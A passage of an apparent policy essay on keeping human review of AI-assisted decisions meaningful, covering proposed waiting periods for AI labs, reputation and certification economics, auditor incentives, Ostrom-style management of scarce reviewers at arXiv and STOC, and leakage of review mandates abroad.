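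On 30 November, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. To limit how fast AI can improve AI, a laboratory that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially, according to the passage quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

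The proposal concerns AI development, but it also limits delegation because it governs when a laboratory may hand research to a new model. It does not require anyone to review the model's work, so compliance is easier to check than under the state insurance laws. An evaluator inside the laboratory can tell when a model started doing research more easily than whether a person read its output carefully.

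Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shortfall from the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competitors. Hockey players faced similar competitive pressure not to wear helmets. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei said only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complied.

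In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even the longer wait would have a modest effect. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay AI far beyond human ability by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because a laboratory can continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

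These are medians or single results from a speculative model, and the true figures could be very different. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement, but a laboratory might avoid a rule about "significantly greater" capabilities by improving its models in many small steps.

The wait, unlike a batch auction, preserves the advantage of finishing first. If one laboratory finishes a model on 1 March and another on 8 March, a 60-day wait lets the first use its model a week earlier than the second. Fixed starting dates, such as the first day of each quarter, would remove that lead, but they would give a laboratory that expected to finish on 2 April a strong reason to rush. Missing the date would delay it by three months, whereas a trader who misses a batch auction waits a tenth of a second for the next one.

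David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules for their own benefit. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that the many small companies with custom models could not. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

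Anthropic would probably benefit from rules that kept competitors out, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people have accused the company of seeking this. But a company can have that motive and still be right about the race, so the design of the rule matters more than the motive. Sacks's argument applies well to the assessments, audits and resident evaluators, whose costs depend little on a company's size. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would mainly delay whoever had just built an unusually capable model, giving slower laboratories time to catch up.

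*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval passages in which Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for either, although strict rules can also keep out new competitors.

Lawmakers could answer much of Sacks's objection by exempting small developers. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, already proposed limiting mandatory tests to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But such an exemption could leave smaller models untested, and VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

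## Customers, reputation and certification

Customers can reward an insurer for keeping human review, in addition to the legal penalty for dropping it. Suppose people pay more for a policy if a doctor really checks each refusal, and this extra income is worth M to the insurer in the units of the original game. An insurer that drops review loses M, which affects its choice in the same way as a delegation charge of that size, so the thresholds are again 1 and 2.

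M is large only if many customers value review and can tell which insurers provide it. If the premium would be worth 6 if every customer paid it, but only a quarter of customers care about review, M is 1.5. If half of that quarter cannot identify a careful insurer, M falls to 0.75, which is too small to change anything.

An insurer may also earn more from review if its competitor doesn't offer it, because everyone who wants review comes to that insurer. The extra that these customers pay then acts like a subsidy for being the only careful insurer, so probably only one of the two will keep review. The market splits, as it does for organic food, and customers who choose the cheaper policy get unreviewed refusals.

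### When customers cannot tell

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can fail when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. In one example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car should change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody will pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

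Suppose that reviewing refusals costs an insurer 10 per customer each year and that customers value it at 15. If half of all insurers review refusals and nobody can tell which half, customers will pay at most 7.5 extra for any policy. The insurers that review refusals then lose at least 2.5 per customer, so some of them stop. Customers then expect less review and pay less for it, until no insurer provides any.

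Health insurance is close to this case, because many customers never receive a refusal and those who do can rarely tell whether a doctor read the file. But reputation can work without perfect information. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where people judge quality imperfectly even after buying, and found that good firms still end up with more customers because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied.

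### How large the premium must be

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows that a company will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) derives the prices at which this condition holds.

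Let k be the yearly cost of review per customer, m the premium over the price of an unreviewed policy, and r the interest rate. The required premium follows in three steps.

1. An insurer that secretly drops review for a year saves k.

2. At the end of the year customers find out, and they never pay it the premium again. It loses a profit of m − k in every later year, which is worth (m − k)/r today.

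3. Honesty pays if (m − k)/r ≥ k, which means m ≥ k(1 + r).

If review costs 10 and the interest rate is 20%, the premium must be at least 12 to keep review honest. A premium of 10 would cover the cost of review, but an insurer earning no profit from its reputation would lose nothing by ruining it. A price war that pushed the premium down to 10 would therefore end honest review, even if customers would have paid 15.

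The extra 2 a year compensates an insurer for what it lost while building its reputation. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has to provide the better product at the price of the worst one until customers trust its quality. A new insurer would lose 10 in its first year, which is exactly what 2 a year is worth at an interest rate of 20%. Klein and Leffler add that companies may compete for customers by spending on advertising and other assets that would be worthless if they lost their good name, so an insurer with an expensive brand has more to lose by cheating.

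The longer customers take to discover low quality, the higher the premium needed to keep a seller honest. The working version of the paper, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), covers two kinds of delay. If customers always find out after n years, the premium must be k(1 + r)ⁿ. If they have a chance d of finding out each year, it must be k(1 + r/d).

| When customers discover that review is a sham | Premium needed if review costs 10 |
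|---|---|
| After one year | 12 |
| After two years | 14.4 |
| After five years | 24.9 |
| With a 50% chance each year | 14 |
| With a 20% chance each year | 20 |
| With a 5% chance each year | 50 |

Customers who value review at 15 will pay for it if they discover cheating within two years, but not if it takes them three. These figures also depend on every customer learning of the cheating as soon as one does. Klein and Leffler note that the premium has to be higher when customers communicate poorly.

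A legal minimum on quality limits how much an insurer can save by cheating, which lowers the premium needed for reputation to keep it honest. If the law requires basic review costing 4, an insurer that promises full review costing 10 can save only 6 by cheating, so the premium it needs falls from 12 to 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 11.2. Shapiro points out that such a minimum also removes cheaper products that some customers would have preferred.

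### What people prefer and what they buy

Most evidence on demand for human review comes from surveys. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies in which patients, clinicians or members of the public made hypothetical choices between health services that used AI. Tuberculosis patients in China were willing to pay $3.25 more for a service from AI and a physician than for one from AI alone. Australians were willing to pay $79 more for radiotherapy in which AI assisted people instead of acting autonomously. These amounts are for different services and ways of paying, so they do not give a general price for review. In 17 of the 30 settings, people cared most about how well the AI worked.

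Screening in Australia is free, so *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) measured how much sooner results would have to arrive for people to accept AI. Two specialists normally read each scan, and results take about 14 days. The 802 participants would accept AI in place of one specialist if results came 10 days sooner. For them to accept AI deciding which scans specialists see at all, results would have to come 21 days sooner, which is impossible because that is longer than the current wait. Opinions differed sharply, with about 42% strongly opposed to AI and another 40% concerned mainly about accuracy, with no clear objection even to AI working alone.

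Some patients want a second check, regardless of who provides it. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 37% said they would pay extra for AI to look for diseases that a doctor might miss. Respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) would pay a median of $5 a month for AI help in medicine, and the same for help in personal finance.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers about customer service early in the year. Half found service easier when companies used generative AI, but 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The results don't show how much customers would pay for access to a person. Reaching a person after something goes wrong is also different from having a person check the decision beforehand.

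Experiments with real money are less encouraging for review. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design computer games with an AI's help, then sold those games and games designed by an AI alone to other participants. Buyers paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference between these premiums could easily be chance, so there was no sign that buyers valued human involvement for its own sake. But unlike a bad game, an insurer's refusal can harm someone, and customers cannot try it out before naming a price, as buyers did with each game.

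Evidence from finance bears more directly on human review. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave customers of a large German savings bank money to invest and advice from either an AI alone or an AI and a banker who had the final say on it. According to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, 137 customers took part. They followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for risky investments, and ended up better off as a result.

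The bankers changed the type of advice without making it worse on average. Customers seemed to follow it mostly because they felt more comfortable with a person involved, not because they expected better advice. A bank could probably get the same response from a banker who approved everything, which is a problem for anyone hoping that customers will police review. Customers also paid nothing for the advice, and *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found no preference for a human adviser over an automated one.

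Some investors pay for access to people. Yang and colleagues give the example of Vanguard, an American investment company that combines automated advice with human advisers. Vanguard has charged roughly 0.3% of a client's savings a year for this, about twice the price of its purely digital service. On savings of $100,000, the difference is around $150 a year. Only part of that difference pays for having someone check the AI, because clients are also buying conversations and financial planning.

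Companies have also reversed automation. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had made after introducing a voice bot. Its union had taken the case to a tribunal and argued that calls were increasing, so the pressure did not come only from customers.

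Both companies brought back people who talk to customers, and customers notice bad service within minutes. In Shapiro's terms, discovery was fast and the premium needed was small. A company that dismissed people who check decisions out of customers' sight might not see a similar reaction for years. None of these studies or cases shows how much people actually pay for a reviewed decision.

### How certification helps

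A certifier can make discovery faster by checking what customers cannot see. For the insurers, certification would have four steps.

1. **Standard.** The certifier defines adequate review. It might require a doctor to decide every refusal, and require the doctors to catch at least 60% of planted errors.

2. **Audit.** An outsider tests whether the insurer meets the standard, using planted errors, secure logs and staffing records.

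3. **Label.** An insurer that passes may display a mark that customers recognise.

4. **Penalty.** An insurer that later fails loses the mark, and the certifier publishes the reason.

Suppose customers have only a 5% chance each year of discovering sham review on their own, so the premium must be 50. If annual audits raise that chance to 50% and cost 1 per customer, the premium falls to 14 + 1 = 15. Customers who value review at 18 would therefore buy it only if it were certified.

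The penalty works only if an insurer that loses the label also loses its premium. The audit has little effect if customers don't recognise the label, or if the certifier quietly lets an insurer that fails the audit keep the label for another year.

### Paying certifiers to be strict

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that gives a client a failing result may lose that client to a more lenient competitor, so auditors can end up in a race to lower their standards.

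*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

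Paying auditors for every violation they find might seem a better way to make them strict. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, show why it can fail. In their model, a government requires AI companies to hire private regulators. A regulator can spend 1 on good tests, which catch 60% of unsafe companies, or spend nothing and catch none. Companies can see which it has chosen, and in the case that matters most they are safe only when they face a good regulator. With a government payment of 1.2 per company, the regulators earn:

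| Payment rule | Good regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| A payment unless the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches no violators and earns no bounty. It loses the 1 it spent on tests, so regulators learn to be careless and companies learn to be unsafe. Under the other rule, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government pays regulators for deterrence even when there are no violations to find.

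Vigilant incentives also have weaknesses. The government must be able to discover some of the violations that regulators miss, so it still needs its own inspectors. And if companies behave safely regardless of who regulates them, a careless regulator earns 1.2 in the model and a good one only 0.2. Regulators may then relax until unsafe behaviour returns. The model covers AI development rather than delegation, but a certifier of human review would face similar incentives.

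A bounty might still work if the government planted the violations. It could arrange for one of an insurer's offices to spend a month approving everything without reading it, and pay the certifier if it noticed. Good behaviour elsewhere would not reduce the number of planted cases.

### What existing labels cover

Few labels guarantee customers that a human has reviewed the work. The best-known certificate for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to show that they meet European rules, will extend to high-risk AI systems. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) accredits American health plans. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, offers a "Human Authored" mark for books.

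| Label | What it covers | Who checks | What it shows about review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's policies, risk assessments and responsibilities for AI | An outside body that the organisation pays | The organisation manages oversight, but not how many decisions people check or how well |
| CE mark under the EU's AI Act | The design of a high-risk AI system | Usually the developer | People can oversee the system, but not that anyone does |
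| NCQA accreditation | A health plan's procedures, including those for refusing care | NCQA, which the plan pays | An appropriate clinician signed the refusals in a sample of files |
| Human Authored | Who wrote a book | Mainly the author, by declaration | Nothing |

NCQA accreditation comes closest to what the insurers need, but it relies on signatures. A stricter version could keep the same inspectors and sample files but add planted errors.

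Human-made labels don't show how carefully a person considered a decision. A refusal that a rushed employee wrote without opening the file could carry one, but an AI-drafted refusal could not, even if a doctor had studied it for twenty minutes. Article 50 of the AI Act is more relevant. It requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The exemption gives publishers a reason to keep human review, but like many of the oversight laws, it sets no standard for the quality of that review.

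### When the harm falls on somebody else

Even a perfect label can earn a seller only what review is worth to the buyer, who may not be the person the decision affects. Many working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, so the person who suffers from a wrongful refusal often did not choose the insurer. Hiring software has the same problem because employers buy it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) has applicants choose between systems with different levels of human involvement, appeals and independent audits, but in practice an applicant who dislikes a system can usually only apply elsewhere.

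Suppose review costs 10, is worth 4 to the buyer and prevents harm worth 12 to other people. Its total benefit of 16 exceeds its cost, but reputation requires a premium of 12 and the buyer will pay only 4. Somebody else has to cover the remaining 8.

A government can set requirements when it is the customer. Many American states already require NCQA accreditation for the private health plans they hire to cover people on low incomes. They could also require proof of effective review and pay for it in the contract. That would protect people on those plans and might persuade an insurer to use the same reviewers for its other customers.

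Liability can also make up the difference. If an insurer expects to pay 8 for the harm each unreviewed policy causes, dropping review saves it 2 instead of 10. The premium needed falls to 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, which a buyer who values review at 4 would pay. A delegation charge too low to protect review on its own can therefore succeed if customers value review and can recognise it.

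## Managing scarce reviewers as a commons

Liability can deter one careless insurer but fail when several are careless, because they share the same courts. Suppose there are two insurers, each would face 100 lawsuits a year if it dropped review, and the courts can decide 100 cases a year in total. If only one insurer drops review, the courts hear every case and the delegation charge is 2.5, which is enough to deter it. If both drop review, the courts can decide only half of the 200 cases, the other patients give up waiting, and the charge falls to 1.25. Each insurer then gets 0.75 but would get 0 if it alone went back to review, so the race is an equilibrium again.

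### When reviewers are a shared resource

Economists call something a common-pool resource, or a commons, if one person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people from using it. Fisheries and shared pastures are the usual examples. The attention of judges, public auditors, scientific referees and volunteer maintainers of free software is similar, because many people use it and pay little or nothing for an extra hour.

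AI makes it much easier to use up reviewers' attention. 闻乐 (2026) recounts how the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool to write up an experiment that Wimmer had never really carried out. The write-up took 54 seconds, but a referee might need hours to discover the problem.

If an insurer sends its own doctors too many files, only its own reviews get worse. Those doctors are therefore not a commons, and the remedies are the ones that make a firm pay for careful review.

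Suppose ten research groups share referees who have 100 hours a month for reviews. If each group submits 5 papers, every paper gets 2 hours and every group gets 10 hours. If one group uses AI to submit 10 papers, it gets about 18 hours and each of the others drops to about 9. If all ten groups submit 10 papers, each group is back to 10 hours, but every paper gets only 1 hour. A group that then returned to 5 papers would get about 5 hours. If groups care mainly about their share of the referees' time, submitting more is a dominant strategy, even though every paper gets less review when all groups do it.

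### Ostrom's eight principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that the users of a commons can sustain it without a government or a private owner taking control, contrary to what many scholars had assumed. She described communities that had managed their own pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter.

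Ostrom drew eight design principles from such cases. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested them against 91 later studies. They identified 77 cases in these studies and recorded, where the evidence allowed, whether the community met each principle and whether it managed the resource successfully. They also split three of the principles in two.

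| Principle | Successes among communities that met it | Successes among those that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Limits on use that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to what users contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
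| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Governments accept the users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Small organisations sit inside larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

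Communities that met a principle did better in every row, although the difference in the last row could fairly easily be due to chance. The counts do not prove that the principles cause success. Villagers who already trust one another may find it easier both to agree on rules and to look after a forest. A forest's condition can also affect how villagers manage it. A study of 95 Indian forests found worse conditions where there were guards, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble.

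### What the principles would require

A group that shares reviewers has to decide who may call on them and how much work the reviewers can do. If 100 reviewers can each spare 30 hours, and every paper needs three proper reviews of 10 hours each, they can handle 100 papers. A limit on submissions per author does not keep the total within 100 if the number of authors keeps growing.

**Contributions.** Applied to peer review, the Törbel rule would bar anyone from submitting more papers than they can help to review. If every paper needs three reviews and its author writes three, the supply of reviews keeps up with demand. If a fifth of papers come from authors who write no reviews, the other authors must write 3.75 reviews for each paper they submit. If half do, the others must write 6.

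The chairs of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, found that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review. For 2027 they limited each author to one such paper. They acknowledge that the limit gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or lend their names to papers they did not work on.

Courts could ask insurers to pay for extra judges, in proportion to the lawsuits they cause, instead of asking for reviews. The courts could then hear all 200 cases, and the charge would stay at 2.5 even if both insurers dropped review. That would make restraint the dominant strategy for each insurer. The extra judges would also cost little in the end, because neither insurer would have much reason to provoke lawsuits.

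**Monitors.** Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal with hired guards. In one, the villagers paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid them, the villagers had no such role, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study. Whoever polices the use of referees should answer to the referees and the authors who depend on them. Someone also has to monitor the condition of the resource. An overfished lake has visibly fewer fish, but an overworked referee may just write shorter reports. A conference would therefore need to track delays, time per paper and how many referees quit.

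**Penalties and disputes.** Penalties could start with returning a careless paper unread, then rise to a one-month limit and later a one-year suspension. Starting small makes sense because honest authors make mistakes and reviewers sometimes accuse the wrong person.

People who share a resource need a way to settle disputes without much time or effort. In Valencia, farmers who share irrigation canals take their complaints to a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. Appeals about reviews are harder to settle this easily, because they may take up the time of the same few experts who do the reviews.

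**Who makes the rules.** Authors and referees should have a say in the rules, since they know where the work piles up. Universities and governments would also have to let them enforce those rules. A university that promotes people for the number of papers they publish gives its staff a strong reason to get around a submission limit, even if it allows one.

### Scientific review in 2026

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is suitable. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter produced almost 9,000 requests for support from its staff and moderators, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were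 sending in many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks (Gault (2026) quotes the statement in full).

From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month across all subjects. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they still take up moderators' time. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

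STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had a similar experience. It received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. For 2027 its organisers limited each author to five papers, published every submission with its authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list of submissions showed 1,665.

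| Principle | arXiv | STOC |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Users and resource | Partly met: new authors need an endorsement from an established one, but there is no limit on the total | Not met: there is no limit on the number of authors or papers |
| 2. Suitable limits and fair contributions | Weakly met: every field has the same cap, and submitters owe no moderation in return | Partly met: each paper costs its authors a video, but this adds no reviewers |
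| 3. A say in the rules | Weakly met: arXiv announced the cap on the day it began | Largely met: a committee of 99 researchers debated the rules and voted |
| 4. Accountable monitors | Met: moderators are researchers in the field | Met: reviewers are researchers, and anyone can count an author's papers |
| 5. Rising penalties | Weakly met: a first offence can bring a year's suspension | Weakly met: the main penalty is losing the paper's place |
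| 6. Cheap disputes | Partly met: authors can appeal, but get no feedback | Partly met: authors can email the chair to ask for an exception |
| 7. Freedom to make rules | Met | Met |
| 8. Layers of organisation | Partly met: subject moderators work under a central office | Partly met: a steering body approved the committee's rules |

arXiv's year-long suspension is for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) quotes its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as saying that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist. With so severe a penalty for a first offence, a high standard of proof is sensible. But it leaves out the thin, competent papers that probably take up more of the moderators' time.

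### Why the numbers still rose

Both arXiv and STOC limited how much each person could submit, but not how many people could do so. Anglers limited to two fish each can still empty a lake if enough of them come. Just 21,076 people could have submitted all of October's arXiv papers without exceeding the cap.

The cap also applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so five researchers who write everything together can still post ten papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around it by taking turns as the uploader.

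High submission limits affect very few authors. ICLR's chairs set a limit of 20 papers per author, which fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. STOC's organisers report that submissions to ICLR still tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000.

Still, the October figure doesn't prove that arXiv's cap failed. If submissions had kept growing at their average rate for the previous two years, there would have been about 41,500 in October, close to the actual number, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the cap. If the heaviest submitters had been sending the worst papers, the moderators' work could have become easier even as the total rose. Shorter delays would therefore be better evidence of success than fewer papers.

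STOC may even have added to arXiv's load. Its call for papers required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the conference's 2 November deadline, which made arXiv's volunteers do work for STOC's. arXiv received 1,789 more papers in October than in September, and STOC's list has 1,665. The rule might explain much of that increase or hardly any of it, because many of those authors would have posted their papers anyway, and some probably did so months earlier.

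The video requirement is more promising than the caps because each extra paper takes its authors more time. It works a little like Törbel's winter-feeding rule, in that researchers may submit only as many papers as they can explain. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must personally give a talk of 20 to 30 minutes, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The videos would total about 700 hours, or 7 hours per committee member, but nobody has to watch them. An author could have an AI explain a proof until they understood it, but that would still serve the purpose of the video.

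Reviewers can use AI too, so reviewing capacity, unlike a pasture, can grow. STOC lets reviewers use language models to check proofs and search earlier work, provided they still judge the paper themselves. ICLR's chairs distinguish between whether a paper is correct, which is mostly objective, and whether it is important, which depends on a research community's taste. AI can probably save reviewers the most time by checking correctness. But tired reviewers may let it decide both. ICLR's chairs already describe reviewers handing their duties to AI as a closely related problem.

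### Volunteers who maintain software

Anyone can use and improve open-source software for free, but a few volunteers often have to check every proposed change. AI lets strangers send these volunteers plausible code and bug reports that nobody has tested.

The volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, paid for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop and only about 5% had identified a real flaw. Each report occupied three or four people for perhaps half an hour, and sometimes much longer. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 person-hours reviewing reports for every real flaw reported. In January 2026 it stopped paying rewards, which removed one reason to send in guesses.

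Other projects have restricted who can contribute. The drawing program tldraw began automatically closing code contributions from outsiders. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, built a system called Vouch, in which a trusted member must vouch for newcomers before they can contribute. This rule makes clear who can contribute, and small projects can apply it because their maintainers often know the regular contributors.

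Projects recruit their maintainers from their contributors, so shutting out strangers protects a project's reviewers now but may leave it with fewer in five years. Science has the same problem. At ICLR, papers with no author qualified to review were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the conference's committee, but the chairs say that many of the papers without a qualified reviewer were excellent.

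### Whether village rules work among strangers

Ostrom's lasting communities were mostly small, and their resources changed slowly. Their members knew one another and expected to keep dealing with each other, which gave them a reason to respect the rules even when no guard was watching. arXiv's moderators handle about 40,000 papers a month, many from strangers, some of whom may need only one more paper to get a job. Submissions doubled in two years, so a limit that suited the moderators in 2024 would be far too generous now.

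Some critics think the principles overlook why the villages succeeded. Michael Taylor and Sara Singleton, whom Cox and colleagues cite, argue that the villages succeeded because they were communities whose members were vulnerable to one another. Other studies in the review found that links to outside markets weakened cooperation, partly because people who could earn a living elsewhere depended less on the shared resource. Cox and colleagues did not test large systems and are unsure whether the principles apply to them. They find it plausible that several do, including fair contributions and cheap ways to settle disputes.

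The usual reply is to nest institutions, since a large group of strangers can consist of small groups whose members know one another. For example, arXiv could give a university department of 50 researchers a shared allowance of 60 papers a month. The department would decide who used it, and colleagues would soon notice if one person took 20. arXiv would then monitor a few thousand departments instead of every author, though it would need a separate route for researchers without a department.

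A larger body could also coordinate the venues. Each one protects its own reviewers, sometimes at the expense of another's. When arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, it began to rely more on outside peer review as a filter, as The Decoder reported, so the work moved to other volunteers. Authors also resubmit rejected papers to other conferences. If each conference accepts a quarter of its submissions and gives each paper three reviews, and authors keep resubmitting, a paper goes through four conferences on average and uses 12 reviews. If conferences passed on their reviews and each new conference added only one, the average would fall to 6. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, argues for re-examining the roles of conferences, journals and repositories in response to AI.

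The argument for nesting is stronger than the evidence for it. Of all the principles, nesting has the weakest support in the cases that Cox and colleagues collected, and those cases concern forests and water, not reviewers. A central body can also spread mistakes. If projects shared their lists of banned contributors, as Vouch allows, one maintainer's unfair decision could get a person banned from all of them.

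AI laboratories may be better placed than scientists to manage a commons. A handful of laboratories depend on a small number of outside evaluators, such as METR, and these laboratories know one another and expect to compete for years. They could agree on how many models the evaluators can examine properly in a year, book evaluation time before each release, and pay into a common fund in proportion to the time they use. As in the Gujarat audit experiment, the laboratories should not pick their own evaluators.

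## How weaker rules elsewhere undermine a mandate

When arXiv turned away some kinds of papers, the work of checking them moved to other volunteers. Similarly, if a country requires human review, unreviewed decisions may continue where the law doesn't apply.

### Ways around a review law

Suppose a country requires a doctor to check every refusal of care. If the law covers only decisions made inside the country, an insurer can move its claims department abroad. A foreign insurer can also sell policies to residents online without opening an office there.

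An insurer may instead stay where it is and reclassify its software, for example by describing an AI that refuses requests as a tool that only sorts files. The EU's AI Act leaves some room for this, because a developer whose system is on the high-risk list can make its own initial judgement that the system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt. The developer must document its reasons and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

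Finally, an insurer that obeys the law may lose customers to competitors the law doesn't cover, whether foreign or domestic. If the law exempts small insurers, for instance, customers may move to them.

A mandate can deter a firm only up to the cost of the cheapest way around it. Suppose a fine adds 2.5 to the cost of dropping review, which would normally make keeping review the dominant strategy. If an insurer can avoid the fine by moving its claims department abroad for only 0.6 a year, it will move, because it gains 1 by undercutting a competitor that keeps review. Both insurers then move and the race resumes. Doubling the fine would change nothing, so the government has to make moving more expensive or less useful.

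### How much leaks away

Leakage is the part of a rule's effect that is undone when unreviewed decisions move outside its reach. The leakage rate is the increase in unreviewed decisions that the rule causes elsewhere, divided by the reduction at home. If a law ends 100 unreviewed decisions at home and 30 reappear abroad, leakage is 30% and the net reduction is 70. The rate exceeds 100% if the law adds more unreviewed decisions abroad than it ends at home. It is negative if the law also reduces them abroad, as when an insurer gets used to careful review and introduces it in its foreign branches.

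The closest evidence comes from climate policy. In an emissions trading system, companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, which gives them a reason to produce elsewhere. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of such systems. Economic models predicted leakage of −8% to 90%, with an average of 27%, but studies of what companies actually did found different results.

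| What might move | What the measurements show |
|---|---|
| Trade in goods | No significant change |
| Electricity generation in neighbouring American states | A small rise in coal power, and a larger but very uncertain rise in other power |
| Emissions within the same company | No significant change overall, but some shifting in China |
| Investment | A significant shift towards places without the system |

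Finding no leakage in trade is only partly reassuring, because for years the EU gave free permits to the industries most likely to lose business. The shift in investment was larger in industries that can move easily. It also appeared in China's trial systems, where a permit cost only about $5 a tonne. A modest cost may therefore be enough to affect where a company builds next, even if the company doesn't move its existing factories.

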